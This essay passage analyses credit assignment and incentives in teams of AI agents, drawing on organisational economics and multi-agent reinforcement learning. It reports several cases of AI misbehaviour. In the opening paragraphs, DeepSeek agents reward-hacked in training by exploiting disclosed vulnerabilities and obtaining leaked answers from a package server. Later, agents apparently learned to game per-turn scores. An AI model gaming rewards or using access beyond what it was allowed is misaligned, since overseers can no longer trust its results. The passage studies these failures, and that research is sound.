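Local scoring can produce agency loss without scheming. An agent that does its best at the wrong goal can look lazy or selfish, though *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that these may seem odd words for software. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces one kind of lazy agent to the structure of the training loss. DeepSeek reports that during training its agents frequently attempted reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained leaked answers from a server that stored software packages. DeepSeek had not staged a threat to the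 agents' survival, and the pursuit of a higher score is enough to explain why agents obtained the leaked answers.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem comes from a sub-task score or a length penalty, developers can change the score or penalty and retrain. If an agent has learned a goal of its own, a new score might only teach it to hide that goal better. Rauba and colleagues have this second case in mind when they argue that custom training rewards are not enough and call for audits, screening and reputation systems. So far, the evidence from ordinary training points much more strongly to flawed scores and penalties than to agents learning their own goals.

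## The case that information problems return even when goals are shared

Suppose developers corrected every faulty score and penalty, so that all the agents in a collective pursued the same result. *Why Organizations Fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2016), a survey of economic research, traces organizational failures to members who don't want to act in the organization's interests and members who lack the information to do so. Better rewards would help only with the first problem. How much trouble would remain depends on how many of a firm's problems come from conflicting interests, a question that Wei Dai and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth debated online in 2022.

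### Dai and Wentworth on what credit is for

Wentworth criticized a proposal for solving hard problems by breaking them up. In the proposal, a person, or a model trained to imitate one, receives a question and a little time to answer it. They can pass parts of the question to copies of themselves, who can divide those parts further. Wentworth called this an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail as real ones do. Most bureaucrats, he wrote, are decent people who are honestly trying to help, so a lack of good intentions does not explain why bureaucracies fail.

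Wentworth pointed to an experiment by the research organization Ought, in which people solved programming puzzles in relay. Each person had about five minutes to work on a puzzle, add notes to a shared document and pass it on. A participant told him that people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in five minutes. The participants had no obvious reason to work against each other, though five minutes is a harsh limit.

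Dai objected that copies of one person, unlike employees, share the same values, and that they also cost far less. Dai argued that economic models of why firms exist and where waste comes from are all based on the assumption that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the waste disappears from the models, and even the existence of large firms becomes puzzling, since everyone could work as an independent contractor.

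Wentworth had studied the same research and concluded that the difficulty of assigning credit was a major limit on firms. Economists usually treat credit as an incentive, but he thought the information it carries mattered at least as much. Knowing which department made the money helps a company decide where to invest next, even if every department head is selfless. Prices also carry information that selfless people need as much as greedy ones. When a flooded mine makes copper more expensive, a builder can see from the price that he should use less of it, without knowing about the flood.

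Dai replied that everyone in a firm has a reason to claim too much credit, so experience with firms can't show which problems would remain if they stopped. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone competed for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. One person's recollection is weak evidence, and Wentworth granted that people shift blame by reflex even at such startups.

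He also described a failure that requires no bad motive. An agent far down the tree ignores its question and sends back an urgent claim that the person at the top supposedly needs to hear. If the claim is persuasive, other agents pass it upward whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the claims that reach the top will be the ones that spread best. A small real example may be the OpenAI agents whose message board led them to share false beliefs about grading.

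### Prices among people who trust each other

Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, supported Wentworth's argument with two cases from his own life. Early in the pandemic, his household spent hours each week negotiating rules, such as how long to heat takeout food in the oven. The housemates then replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per microcovid (a one-in-a-million chance of catching covid), a price they calculated from what an infection would cost everyone in the house. A dinner that carried 40 microcovids cost $40, and nobody had to argue about whether it was allowed. The household then spent far less time negotiating.

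At Lightcone, people who want a colleague to stay late or move desks often offer to pay them. Sometimes the colleague asks for far more than expected, which reveals a burden the asker had missed. If a late meeting is worth $100 to the asker and the colleague would need $300, they can decide against it by comparing the two figures, without either having to explain their whole week.

Pace's cases show that prices save explanation, but the cases still involve some conflicts of interest. His housemates reported their risks honestly, yet each enjoyed their own dinners while everyone shared the danger, and the charge corrected that too. Likewise, a colleague who stays late gives up an evening. A cleaner case would be two copies of a model that both need the same hour of computing time. If one estimates that the hour would add 5 points to the team's score and the other estimates 8, a scheduler can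 use the estimates as prices, with no payment involved, and give the hour to the second copy without reading either one's work.

Dai agreed that prices carry information, but added that they are less accurate when people's interests conflict. People then misstate what something is worth to them, and some trades that would have benefited both sides never happen.

### Economics without conflicting interests

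Dai was too sweeping about economics, and Wentworth was too quick to see a gap in it. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began developing team theory in the 1950s to study people who have the same goal but different information. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe its basic model. Let x be the state of the world. Member i sees only a signal yᵢ that depends on x, and follows a rule αᵢ that turns the signal into an action. The team looks for the rules that maximize

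E[ω(x, α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ))]

where ω is the team's payoff, which is the same for every member, and E is the average over possible states.

Nobody in this model is selfish, but the team can still do worse than one person who sees everything. Suppose two agents each know one yes-or-no fact, each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and the right answer depends on whether the facts match. Without communication, either agent is right half the time. If one agent tells the other its fact but 10% of messages arrive wrong, the team is right 90% of the time, and stronger motivation would not change either figure.

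Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee that agents will find the best way to pursue it. When a team has the best possible rules, no member can improve the result by changing only their own. But a team can also reach that point with worse rules, unless its payoffs are smooth and have a single peak. For example, suppose two agents can exchange data in format A or format B, and the team scores 1 if both use A, 2 if both use B and 0 if they differ. An agent gains by switching to B only if its partner already uses B more than a third of the time. Two agents that both start out using A more than two-thirds of the time will therefore settle on A, even if a training program measures each one's effect on the team's score perfectly.

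Team theory also applies to dividing work. Jacques Crémer showed in 1980 that a firm should group its units so that transfers between divisions are as predictable as possible. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator should give one agent the parts of a task whose requirements are likely to change together. Prat found in 2002 that team members should see the world in similar ways when their actions have to fit together, and in different ways when one person's action can substitute for another's. This suggests using copies of one model to write connected modules and a mixture of models to search for flaws.

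### What free labor cannot buy

Garicano and Prat say the theory's main weakness is that it doesn't specify what different arrangements of information cost. Dai's last reply was about that cost. Working out what an action costs someone else may take a lot of labor, but that hardly matters if labor is nearly free. Dai asked why shared values and unlimited free labor would not be enough to overcome the problems of human organizations.

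Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, added an argument for Dai's side. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but developers who use one model throughout can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted this point.

Some costs don't fall with the price of labor, however. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits the speedup from s workers to

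1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

When 90% of the work can run in parallel, ten workers finish at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish more than 10 times as fast. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this limit, known as Amdahl's law, on teams of up to five copies of a model working through 20 programming subtasks. When the subtasks were mostly independent, larger teams were usually faster. When most of them depended on earlier ones, teams with assigned subtasks used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and worked only 1.13 times as fast.

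Communication is another bottleneck. If every agent talks to every other, five agents have 10 channels between them and a hundred have 4,950. A central coordinator reduces the hundred agents' channels to about a hundred, but it then has to process everything they send. Even if adding a second coordinator is free, splitting the messages between the two means each has only half the information. Longer context windows and better summaries would let one coordinator process more, so this limit should matter less as models improve.

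### Fast plans and slow profits

Coase asked why a market economy contains firms at all. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organizations that run on instructions. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks the reverse question of why planning doesn't replace markets altogether, given that computers let companies solve ever larger planning problems.

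Branwen answers that firms and markets form two nested learning loops. In the fast inner loop, managers and algorithms make plans and judge them by internal measures, such as the number of daily users. These measures only approximate what the company needs, so its plans can drift from reality. The slow outer loop is profit and loss. Bankruptcy is a very poor training signal because it gives one bit of feedback on perhaps billions of decisions, but it is hard to manipulate.

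In 2018, DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag. During matches, the agents learned from frequent internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Between matches, a slower process replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones and adjusted their internal rewards based on which agents won. Learning from wins alone would have been extremely slow, while an agent trained only on internal rewards could collect points even as its team lost.

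A firm's plans can drift away from its goals even when no one is selfish. Every employee may try to increase user numbers because they all believe that more users will mean more profit. If they are wrong, they might even take longer to notice because they all agree.

In an AI collective, the inner loop consists of the orchestrator's plans, the reviews agents give each other, and any scores for sub-tasks or for delegating (which Moonshot scores). During training, the outer loop is the score for the finished task, which might be based on whether a program runs. After release, it is whether customers keep paying for the system and whether the developer keeps it.

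Developers can make better use of an outer loop than markets can. Branwen observes that companies vary and compete but can't replicate themselves, so efficient firms don't take over the way efficient organisms do. A developer can copy a collective, change one instruction and run both versions on the same thousand tasks. This advantage is large in programming, where tests give quick results. It is much smaller for a collective that writes business strategies, because its reviewers might approve bad plans for years before the losses appear.

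### Copies with the same aims

Patel's argument for fully automated firms implies that copies with shared aims and complete records should work almost like one mind. Rauba and colleagues attribute the trouble to private aims combined with private information. If information is a problem in itself, copies with identical aims should still lose information at handoffs, duplicate work and neglect goals that no agent is responsible for.

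In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half the information each on 32 kinds of puzzle, such as a maze in which each copy could see only some of the squares. The copies had no separate payoffs and could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages. Across 11 models, pairs scored on average 28% lower than a single copy that saw the whole puzzle. The copies sometimes invented facts that neither had seen, failed to ask for information they lacked, or accepted an answer without checking it.

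A single copy that received both halves in separate pieces kept 93% to 99% of its full score. Combining the information was therefore easy, and most of the loss came from having to combine it through conversation. This result supports Patel's argument where complete records fit into one context window. Telling the pairs to cite their sources, ask questions, list their combined facts and recheck answers recovered about 38% of the loss. More capable models also lost less, so current models probably do better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025 and were two of the strongest tested.

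Mieczkowski and colleagues found duplicated work in a second experiment, in which copies chose their own subtasks. The copies edited the same files at the same time, overwrote finished work and started on functions before the parts they needed existed. The median self-organizing team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned subtasks. The median number of failed tests was 19 for the self-organizing teams and 4 for the others. Assigning the work changed what each agent knew about its teammates' jobs but left its goal the same. Self-organizing teams did spend less time waiting for slow members, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work.

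More communication does not always solve the problem. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents often told each other their plans and then didn't follow them, or failed to anticipate what their partners would do. In an analysis of seven multi-agent frameworks, summarized in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues attributed about 42% of failures to poor specifications and system design and 37% to breakdowns between agents. These categories don't distinguish missing information from bad incentives, so they are less direct evidence for the informational explanation than the split puzzles are.

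*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites experiments by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier agents playing very simple games cooperated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. Identical weights may let an agent guess what its partner will do, but they don't give it access to a fact that only its partner has read.

Puzzles with a single stated goal can't test whether agents neglect other goals. This is easier to study in experiments that give agents separate roles in an organization. Suppose, for example, that three agents who all care about privacy build a customer database. One publishes birth dates, another postcodes and the third job titles, each under the same customer number. Each list looks harmless alone, but together they identify people. No agent has the job of checking the combination, so none sees the danger. Raising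 the reward for privacy would help only if it led someone to look at all three lists. Since the agents already care about privacy, seeing the lists together would be enough.

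## Whether a shared reward prevents free-riding

A team reward gives every agent the same score to raise. People who share the proceeds of their work also have a common interest in a good result, but economic theory predicts that each will do too little. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traced this free-riding to the rule that team members' pay must add up to the team's output. Whether AI agents free-ride for the same reason depends on whether their rewards must also add up to the team's output.

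### Ten workers who divide their output

Suppose ten workers each choose an effort e, and the team's output is the sum of their efforts. Effort lowers a worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra unit lowers it by more than the last. Everyone can see the total output but not how hard anyone else worked.

The team does best if each worker continues until a little more effort costs as much as it produces, which happens at e = 1. Output is then 10, the workers' costs come to 5, and the surplus is 5. If the workers split the output equally, however, each receives only a tenth of what they add. A worker therefore chooses e to maximize

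e/10 − e²/2

which gives e = 0.1. Output falls to 1, costs to 0.05 and the surplus to 0.95. Each worker ends up with 0.095, although all of them would get 0.5 if everyone worked fully.

Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. A worker with a share s puts in effort s, so total effort is still 1, but a team that gives everything to one member has a surplus of only 0.5. Holmstrom proved that no other rule for dividing exactly the output would get the workers to choose e = 1. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a version of the proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay.

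To see the proof in the example, suppose some rule led everyone to choose e = 1. A worker who eased off to 0.9 would save 0.095 in effort and reduce output by 0.1. To deter this, the rule has to cut the worker's pay by at least 0.095. The team's output doesn't show who eased off, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by that much, or 0.95 in total. But total pay can fall by only 0.1, because the rule always pays out exactly what the team produced.

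A team can prevent free-riding by letting someone else keep part of the output. For example, each worker could receive a bonus of 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. Anyone who worked less would lose 0.9 to save at most 0.5. An owner would keep the remaining 1, or the whole output if the team missed its target. Holmstrom concluded that firms with partly separate owners have an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among their members.

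The bonus doesn't guarantee success, though. If nine workers do nothing, the tenth would have to supply all ten units at a cost of 50, so everyone doing nothing is also a stable outcome. Many teams of language models get a similar reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Holmstrom's result also assumes that workers don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that workers who dislike risk can sometimes reach the efficient outcome without an outside owner. His "massacre" contract punishes all but one worker when output is low.

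### Paying everyone the full output

In *Anti-Sharing*, Kirstein and Cooter proposed paying each worker the team's whole output in exchange for a fixed fee. A worker in the example would then choose e = 1, which maximizes e − e²/2, whatever the others did. The ten payments of 10 would total 100, while the team produces only 10. A fee of 9 from each worker would cover the difference and leave each of them 0.5 after the cost of effort.

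It is hard to find someone to make the payments. For each extra unit of output, an outsider would receive one unit and pay out ten, losing nine. Kirstein and Cooter (2006), in *Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams*, show that a team member who takes on this role does no work. In the example, the other nine would still produce a surplus of 4.5, far more than the 0.95 from equal sharing. But if the task required everyone to contribute, the idle member would make it fail.

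Reinforcement learning can give every agent the full team reward without anyone having to fund it. The reward is a number in a training program, and the program can copy it to ten agents as easily as to one. If the team scores 10, each agent receives 10. Nobody has to charge a fee or lose money when the score rises.

Holmstrom's result would apply again if developers divided the score among agents whose rewards also fell with their own effort. Without that penalty, dividing the score by ten would only shrink the learning steps, and a larger step size would undo that. Suppose the training program deducted e²/2 from each agent's reward for the computing it used. An agent that received a tenth of the score would do best at e = 0.1, and an agent that received the full score would do best at e = 1. Companies that each own an agent and split a customer's payment are in the same position as the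 ten workers, because a payment, unlike a score, can't be given in full to each of them.

### Separate learners with one gradient

An agent that receives the full team reward has a reason to contribute, but it still has to learn which of its actions help. Agents can learn this separately. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2000), Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that if every agent follows a policy gradient on the team reward, their combined updates are the same as those of a central program that adjusts the joint policy.

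The proof rests on a property of logarithms. If two agents choose their actions separately, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of the two agents' probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log P(a₁, a₂) = log π₁(a₁ | o₁) + log π₂(a₂ | o₂)

Here a is an action, o is what the agent observes, and π is its policy. A central program would multiply the team reward by the derivative of this sum with respect to each parameter. The first agent's parameters appear only in the first term, so the second term's derivative with respect to them is zero. That leaves the reward times the derivative of the log-probability of the first agent's action, which that agent can compute without knowing what its partner did.

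The same reasoning applies if the second agent reads a message from the first before acting, because the message is then part of o₂. The theorem requires the agents to receive the same reward and learn at the same time, but they don't need a manager or even to know that they have teammates. Splitting a system into many agents therefore doesn't by itself remove their common objective.

Choosing actions separately limits what agents can do together. Peshkin and colleagues imagine one agent choosing a drink and another choosing food, where the best diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If the agents chose separately with these frequencies, 18% of the meals would be mismatched, which a single message between them could prevent.

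As with the two data formats, agents that follow the team's gradient can settle on a poor result. In a game that Peshkin and colleagues tested, one agent could take a safe reward of 5 for the team or enter a round in which both agents had to choose the same action. A match gave the team 10 and a mismatch gave it −10. If the second agent picked each action at least a quarter of the time, the first could do no better than play safe. But when the first always played safe, the second's choice had no effect on the reward, so it had no reason to become more predictable.

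The learners often started to move toward the safe option, but in all ten runs they ended close to the best score. They did less well in some informal experiments with simulated soccer. Against one defensive opponent and more than two that chased the ball, the learners mostly rushed to their own goal and stayed there. Both had settled on the same unambitious strategy, and neither was free-riding on the other.

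### Noise and team size

The theorem of Peshkin and colleagues doesn't remove the noise that teammates add to each agent's update, so a large team can still learn slowly. If a team's score is the sum of independent contributions from 100 agents, and each contribution has the same variance, each agent accounts for 1% of the variance in the score.

In the earlier example of agents choosing between helpful and useless actions, a typical update for a team of about a hundred was ten times as large as the average update, even after subtracting a baseline. Averaging over m trials divides this noise by the square root of m, so it takes about 100 trials to reduce the noise to the size of the average update, compared with about 25 for a team of 25. Learning therefore slows roughly in proportion to team size.

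*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives a general approximation for the variance of one agent's update in a team of N:

variance from its own exploration + (N − 1) × variance from each other agent

As the team grows, developers need more trials per update to keep the error constant. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues informally that spreading one final score evenly over a longer record of messages and decisions causes a similar problem.

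A shared reward can slow learning in a way that a better algorithm can't fix. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagnell and Ng, studies a task in which each agent has one right action and one wrong one, and the team reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. With 100 agents, the reward has 101 possible values, so one trial provides at most 6.66 bits of information. Identifying all the right actions takes 100 bits, so the team needs at least 16 trials. If each agent saw its own result instead, one trial would be enough.

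For n agents to come close to the best score, Bagnell and Ng prove that an algorithm that uses only the team reward may need at least

(0.32n − 1.39) ÷ ln(n + 1)

trials. They give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights that gets one trial a day. The formula gives a minimum of about 2,780 days, and their own rough estimate of what learning might take is on the order of 100,000. With local rewards, the number of trials can grow only with the logarithm of n, so doubling the team adds a fixed number of trials. That result assumes that each agent directly affects only a few neighbors and that the agents try out enough different actions.

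This is a worst case, and most teams of language models have far fewer than 100,000 members. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured noise in small teams, comparing the team reward with difference rewards, which estimate what the team would lose without a given agent. In teams of three, the difference reward for one of the roles was 41% as noisy as the team reward. This fell to 15% with six agents and 9% with nine.

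In teams of nine, agents trained on the less noisy signal learned faster in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a related signal was also less noisy but did not improve training. Noise from teammates therefore seems to be a minor problem in very small teams, but it can matter with as few as nine agents.

### Lazy agents

Noise slows learning, but it doesn't consistently push an agent toward doing less, so it doesn't explain why some agents learn to leave the work to others. Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind described such "lazy agents" in their 2018 work on value decomposition, a method that learns to express a team's expected score as a sum of one term per agent. Once one agent had learned something useful, a second agent's early attempts could interfere with it and lower the team's score, which discouraged the second agent from learning.

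Suppose a trained agent collects 8 apples alone, but the total falls to 6 when a beginner joins and keeps blocking its path. Two trained agents would collect 12. The beginner can raise the team's score from 6 to 8 by staying out of the way, so the policy gradient makes it more likely to do nothing. A central program that followed the joint gradient would make the same change. The team then gets stuck at 8, because an idle agent rarely tries the actions that would teach it to help.

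*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* reports that this problem also develops in agents that take turns, even though each has to build on what the other has just done. The paper examines ReMA, a training method in which two agents solve math problems through conversation. A planner breaks down the problem and monitors progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. Both use the same weights and differ only in their instructions. Training gives every turn the same credit, based on the final answer.

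In one conversation, the agents had to count the ways of arranging the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the calculation itself, overlooked the repeated E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank response, and when the planner ended the discussion, it gave 2,520 as the final answer.

To find out how common this was, the researchers measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to all the text in that turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

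The researchers also compared scores on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and on seven math benchmarks including MATH500. These are the percentages for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | MATH500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 52.0 |
| ReMA, with a prompt against trivial responses | 75.6 | not reported |
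| Two agents, trained with the researchers' remedy | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| One agent, trained alone | 75.5 | 55.1 |

The paper gives 78.4 for the remedy on MATH500 in its comparison of influence and 78.6 in its main results, a difference of one problem. The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, so it is weak evidence that training did any harm, and the average over all seven benchmarks rose. It matters more that the trained pair did worse on average than a single trained agent. The second agent added a conversation to manage but not enough useful work to make up for it.

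### The incentive for short conversations

The researchers attribute much of the laziness to a detail of the training loss. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the conversation, so that long conversations don't dominate training. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the short one gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn of the long one gets 1/6. If the updates are otherwise the same size, training reinforces the choice that led to the short conversation three times as strongly as the choice that led to the long one.

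In the first 20 steps of training, conversations with blank or copied responses consistently had fewer turns on average than those without them.

This explanation is incomplete, because dividing by T also makes training penalize a short failure three times as strongly as a long one. The paper says short failures receive a smaller penalty, which contradicts its own formula. If short and long conversations succeeded equally often and training subtracted the average score, the two effects would cancel on average. Dividing by T can still favor short conversations on problems where they do better than average.

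The experiments support removing the division by T more strongly than the theory does. With the full remedy, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3 on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems. Restoring the division reduced the score to 47.9. Leaving the division out but removing another part of the remedy, a reward for influence, reduced it to 45.3.

The training program calculates that reward by comparing the probability of the next turn with and without the current one, then averaging the result over similar turns from other attempts so that the estimate depends less on exact wording. The remedy also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. It rewards a restart if ignoring the old work makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one.

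An agent can influence its teammates without contributing anything useful. The planner's mistaken 2,520 strongly influenced the reasoner, which simply repeated it. The remedy limits the risk of rewarding such influence by giving the influence reward a weight of only 0.1 and keeping the reward for the final answer. When the researchers instead added a separate model's score for each turn to ReMA, training collapsed within about 30 steps. They suspect that the agents had learned to raise those scores without solving the problems.

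The reasoner had no private incentive to do less. It shared the planner's weights and reward, and the division by T applied to the whole conversation, including the planner's turns. Holmstrom's workers put in too little effort because they receive only part of what they produce, and paying them the full output would solve that. The reasoner already received the full team reward, so a larger share could not have helped. ReMA's training could not distinguish a blank response from a useful calculation when both came before the same final answer.

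## Whether local rewards can be made to agree with the team's goal

A training program could tell a blank response from a useful calculation by comparing the team's score with what it would have been without each one. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, based a reward on this comparison in the late 1990s. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived. Researchers now usually call it the difference reward.

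For agent i, it is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

where z is the list of every agent's actions and G is the team's score. "Without i" can mean that the agent is absent or that a default action replaces the one it took. If a team scores 10 and would have scored 7 without one of its agents, that agent receives 3.

This is a local reward, because each agent gets its own number, but no agent can raise it at the team's expense. To see why, let agent i switch from action a to action b while the others keep their actions. The second term leaves out whatever agent i did, so it is the same in both cases and cancels:

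Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a)

The agent's reward rises or falls by exactly as much as the team's score. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this kind of agreement "factored". *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* explains that a system stays factored if the developer subtracts from the team's score any quantity that depends only on the other agents. The team reward is the case in which the developer subtracts nothing.

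### A crowded bar

The bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, shows how poorly a local reward can match the common good. In a simple version, people who stay home get nothing, and x visitors to a bar get a total enjoyment of x × e^(−x/5).

| Visitors | Enjoyment per visitor | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.449 | 1.797 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 1.839 |
| 6 | 0.301 | 1.807 |
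| 20 | 0.018 | 0.366 |

Total enjoyment at the bar is highest with five visitors. If each person's reward is their own enjoyment, a sixth person gains 0.301 by coming, so they come. Everyone after that comes too, because a visitor's enjoyment never quite falls to zero. With 20 people in the bar, total enjoyment is a fifth of what it was with five.

The fifth visitor comes because their difference reward is 1.839 − 1.797 = 0.042, but a sixth stays home because theirs would be 1.807 − 1.839 = −0.032.

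The two rewards differ by the harm a visitor does to the others. A sixth visitor enjoys 0.301 but reduces the other five people's enjoyment from 1.839 to 1.506, a loss of 0.333. A closely related idea comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good collective outcomes. Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 that each participant in a collective decision should pay for the loss their presence causes to everyone else. A sixth visitor who paid a Clarke charge of 0.333 would be left with 0.301 − 0.333 = −0.032, which equals the difference reward. Clarke's charges also give people a reason to be honest about what they want. A training program doesn't need this, because the developer writes the agents' rewards and already knows them.

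The visitors' personal enjoyments add up to the total enjoyment, like the shares of Holmström's ten workers. Difference rewards don't have to add up to the total. With five visitors, they sum to 0.21, while the total enjoyment is 1.839.

If agents' rewards add up to the team's score, any change that benefits every agent must also benefit the team. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) considered this attractive property in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* but rejected it as a design rule. The problem is that agents also act when only they benefit, as the sixth visitor does by coming.

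### Rewards that agents can learn from

The team reward would also give the sixth visitor a reason to stay home, since going would lower it from 1.839 to 1.807. Its weakness is that teammates' actions add noise to it. Wolpert and Tumer measured this with learnability, which is how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own actions compared with everyone else's.

Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on 168 simulated agents. Every week, each agent chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, where the visitors' total enjoyment on any night peaked when six came. Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward from each night and usually chose a night with a high estimate.

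An agent might go on Monday two weeks in a row. Monday's crowd doesn't change, but the total enjoyment on the other six nights falls from 9 to 8. The team reward also falls by 1, so the agent wrongly lowers its estimate of Monday's value. The difference reward stays the same because the other six nights appear in both of its terms and cancel. The researchers estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward.

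With seven good nights for six people each, there was room for only 42 of the 168 agents. The best solution was to send six agents to each of six nights and crowd the remaining 132 into the seventh. These were typical results in week 2,000:

| Reward for each agent | Factored? | Total enjoyment in the week |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's enjoyment | no | 3.25 |
| Team reward | yes | 6.01 |
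| Difference reward | approximately | 13.05 |

Only the agents with difference rewards had found the best arrangement, which requires 132 of them to attend a night when each one's equal share is almost nothing. If one of these agents moved to a night with six visitors, its share would rise to 0.311, but the team's total would fall by 0.027. An agent rewarded with its share therefore moves, while one with a difference reward stays. Agents with the team reward also reached the best arrangement, but only after about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards took.

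*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a factored system generally can't make every agent's reward completely independent of the other agents, which limits how learnable the rewards can be. In the bar, whether a visit helps depends on how many other people come, so a reward that agrees with the team's goal has to depend on that number too.

### Choosing the default action

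The difference reward is factored whatever the default action is. With the other agents' actions held fixed, changing the default shifts all of an agent's possible rewards by the same amount, so its best action stays the same. But the default can greatly affect how noisy the reward is.

Suppose one agent writes a module that a program can't run without. If the default is to delete the module, the second term is always zero, and the difference reward equals the team reward, with all its noise. If the default is an ordinary working version of the module, faults elsewhere in the program affect both terms, so their effects largely cancel.

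Deletion can also change more than the developer intends. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), removing one agent's findings partly measured how well the agent that wrote the final report handled an unfamiliar gap in its input. More generally, Zhang's survey notes that different reference actions define different quantities. For example, a credit of 3 means something different when an agent is compared with its absence than when it is compared with a mediocre replacement.

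A developer can also average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each, instead of picking one default. Wolpert and Tumer called this version the aristocrat utility. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, they found that it and a new variant of the wonderful life utility could do significantly better than their earlier rewards.

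### The counterfactual baseline

Calculating a difference reward usually means running the task again for each agent, or knowing the formula for the team's score. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra runs with a prediction. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, which is a network that estimates the team's total future score Q for any combination of actions. The agents use the critic only during training. The credit for agent i is

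Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with a′ in place of agent i's action)

where s is the situation, a is the list of actions the agents took, and the sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken. That sum is the counterfactual baseline, the expected team score if one agent's action were redrawn from its own policy while the others' actions stayed fixed.

This works well in the earlier example of two agents that each choose between a helpful action worth one point and a useless one. If the second agent is helpful, the team scores 2 when the first agent is helpful and 1 when it isn't, so the first agent's baseline is 1.5. A helpful action earns a credit of +½, which the rule multiplies by a derivative of +½. A useless action earns −½, which the rule multiplies by −½, so both actions give a change of +¼.

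If the second agent was useless, the score and the baseline are both one point lower, and the change is again +¼. Every trial therefore gives exactly the true gradient, and adding a hundred teammates would not make it noisier, as it would with the team reward.

Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. If b is the baseline and θ is a parameter of the agent's policy, the average amount that b contributes to the update is

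Σ π(a) × b × d log π(a)/dθ = b × Σ dπ(a)/dθ = b × d(1)/dθ = 0

The first step uses the fact that the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. The probabilities of all the agent's actions always add up to 1, so any increase in one comes with an equal total decrease in the others. The argument requires b to be the same whichever action the agent draws. The counterfactual baseline meets this requirement, although it may depend on the other agents' actions and on the agent's own policy.

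Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as it could shoot. The table gives average win rates in percent. Under the hand-written rule, every unit moved into range and attacked the same enemy.

| Units on each side | Hand-written rule | Same critic with an ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
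| 3 marines | 35 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 39 | 47 |

COMA's lead over the ordinary baseline is within the margin of error with three marines and clearer with five. In the mixed battle, the hand-written rule beat COMA's average, and the best COMA agents barely beat the rule, at 65%. These were strong results in 2017 for agents with such a limited view, but they are now mainly of historical interest.

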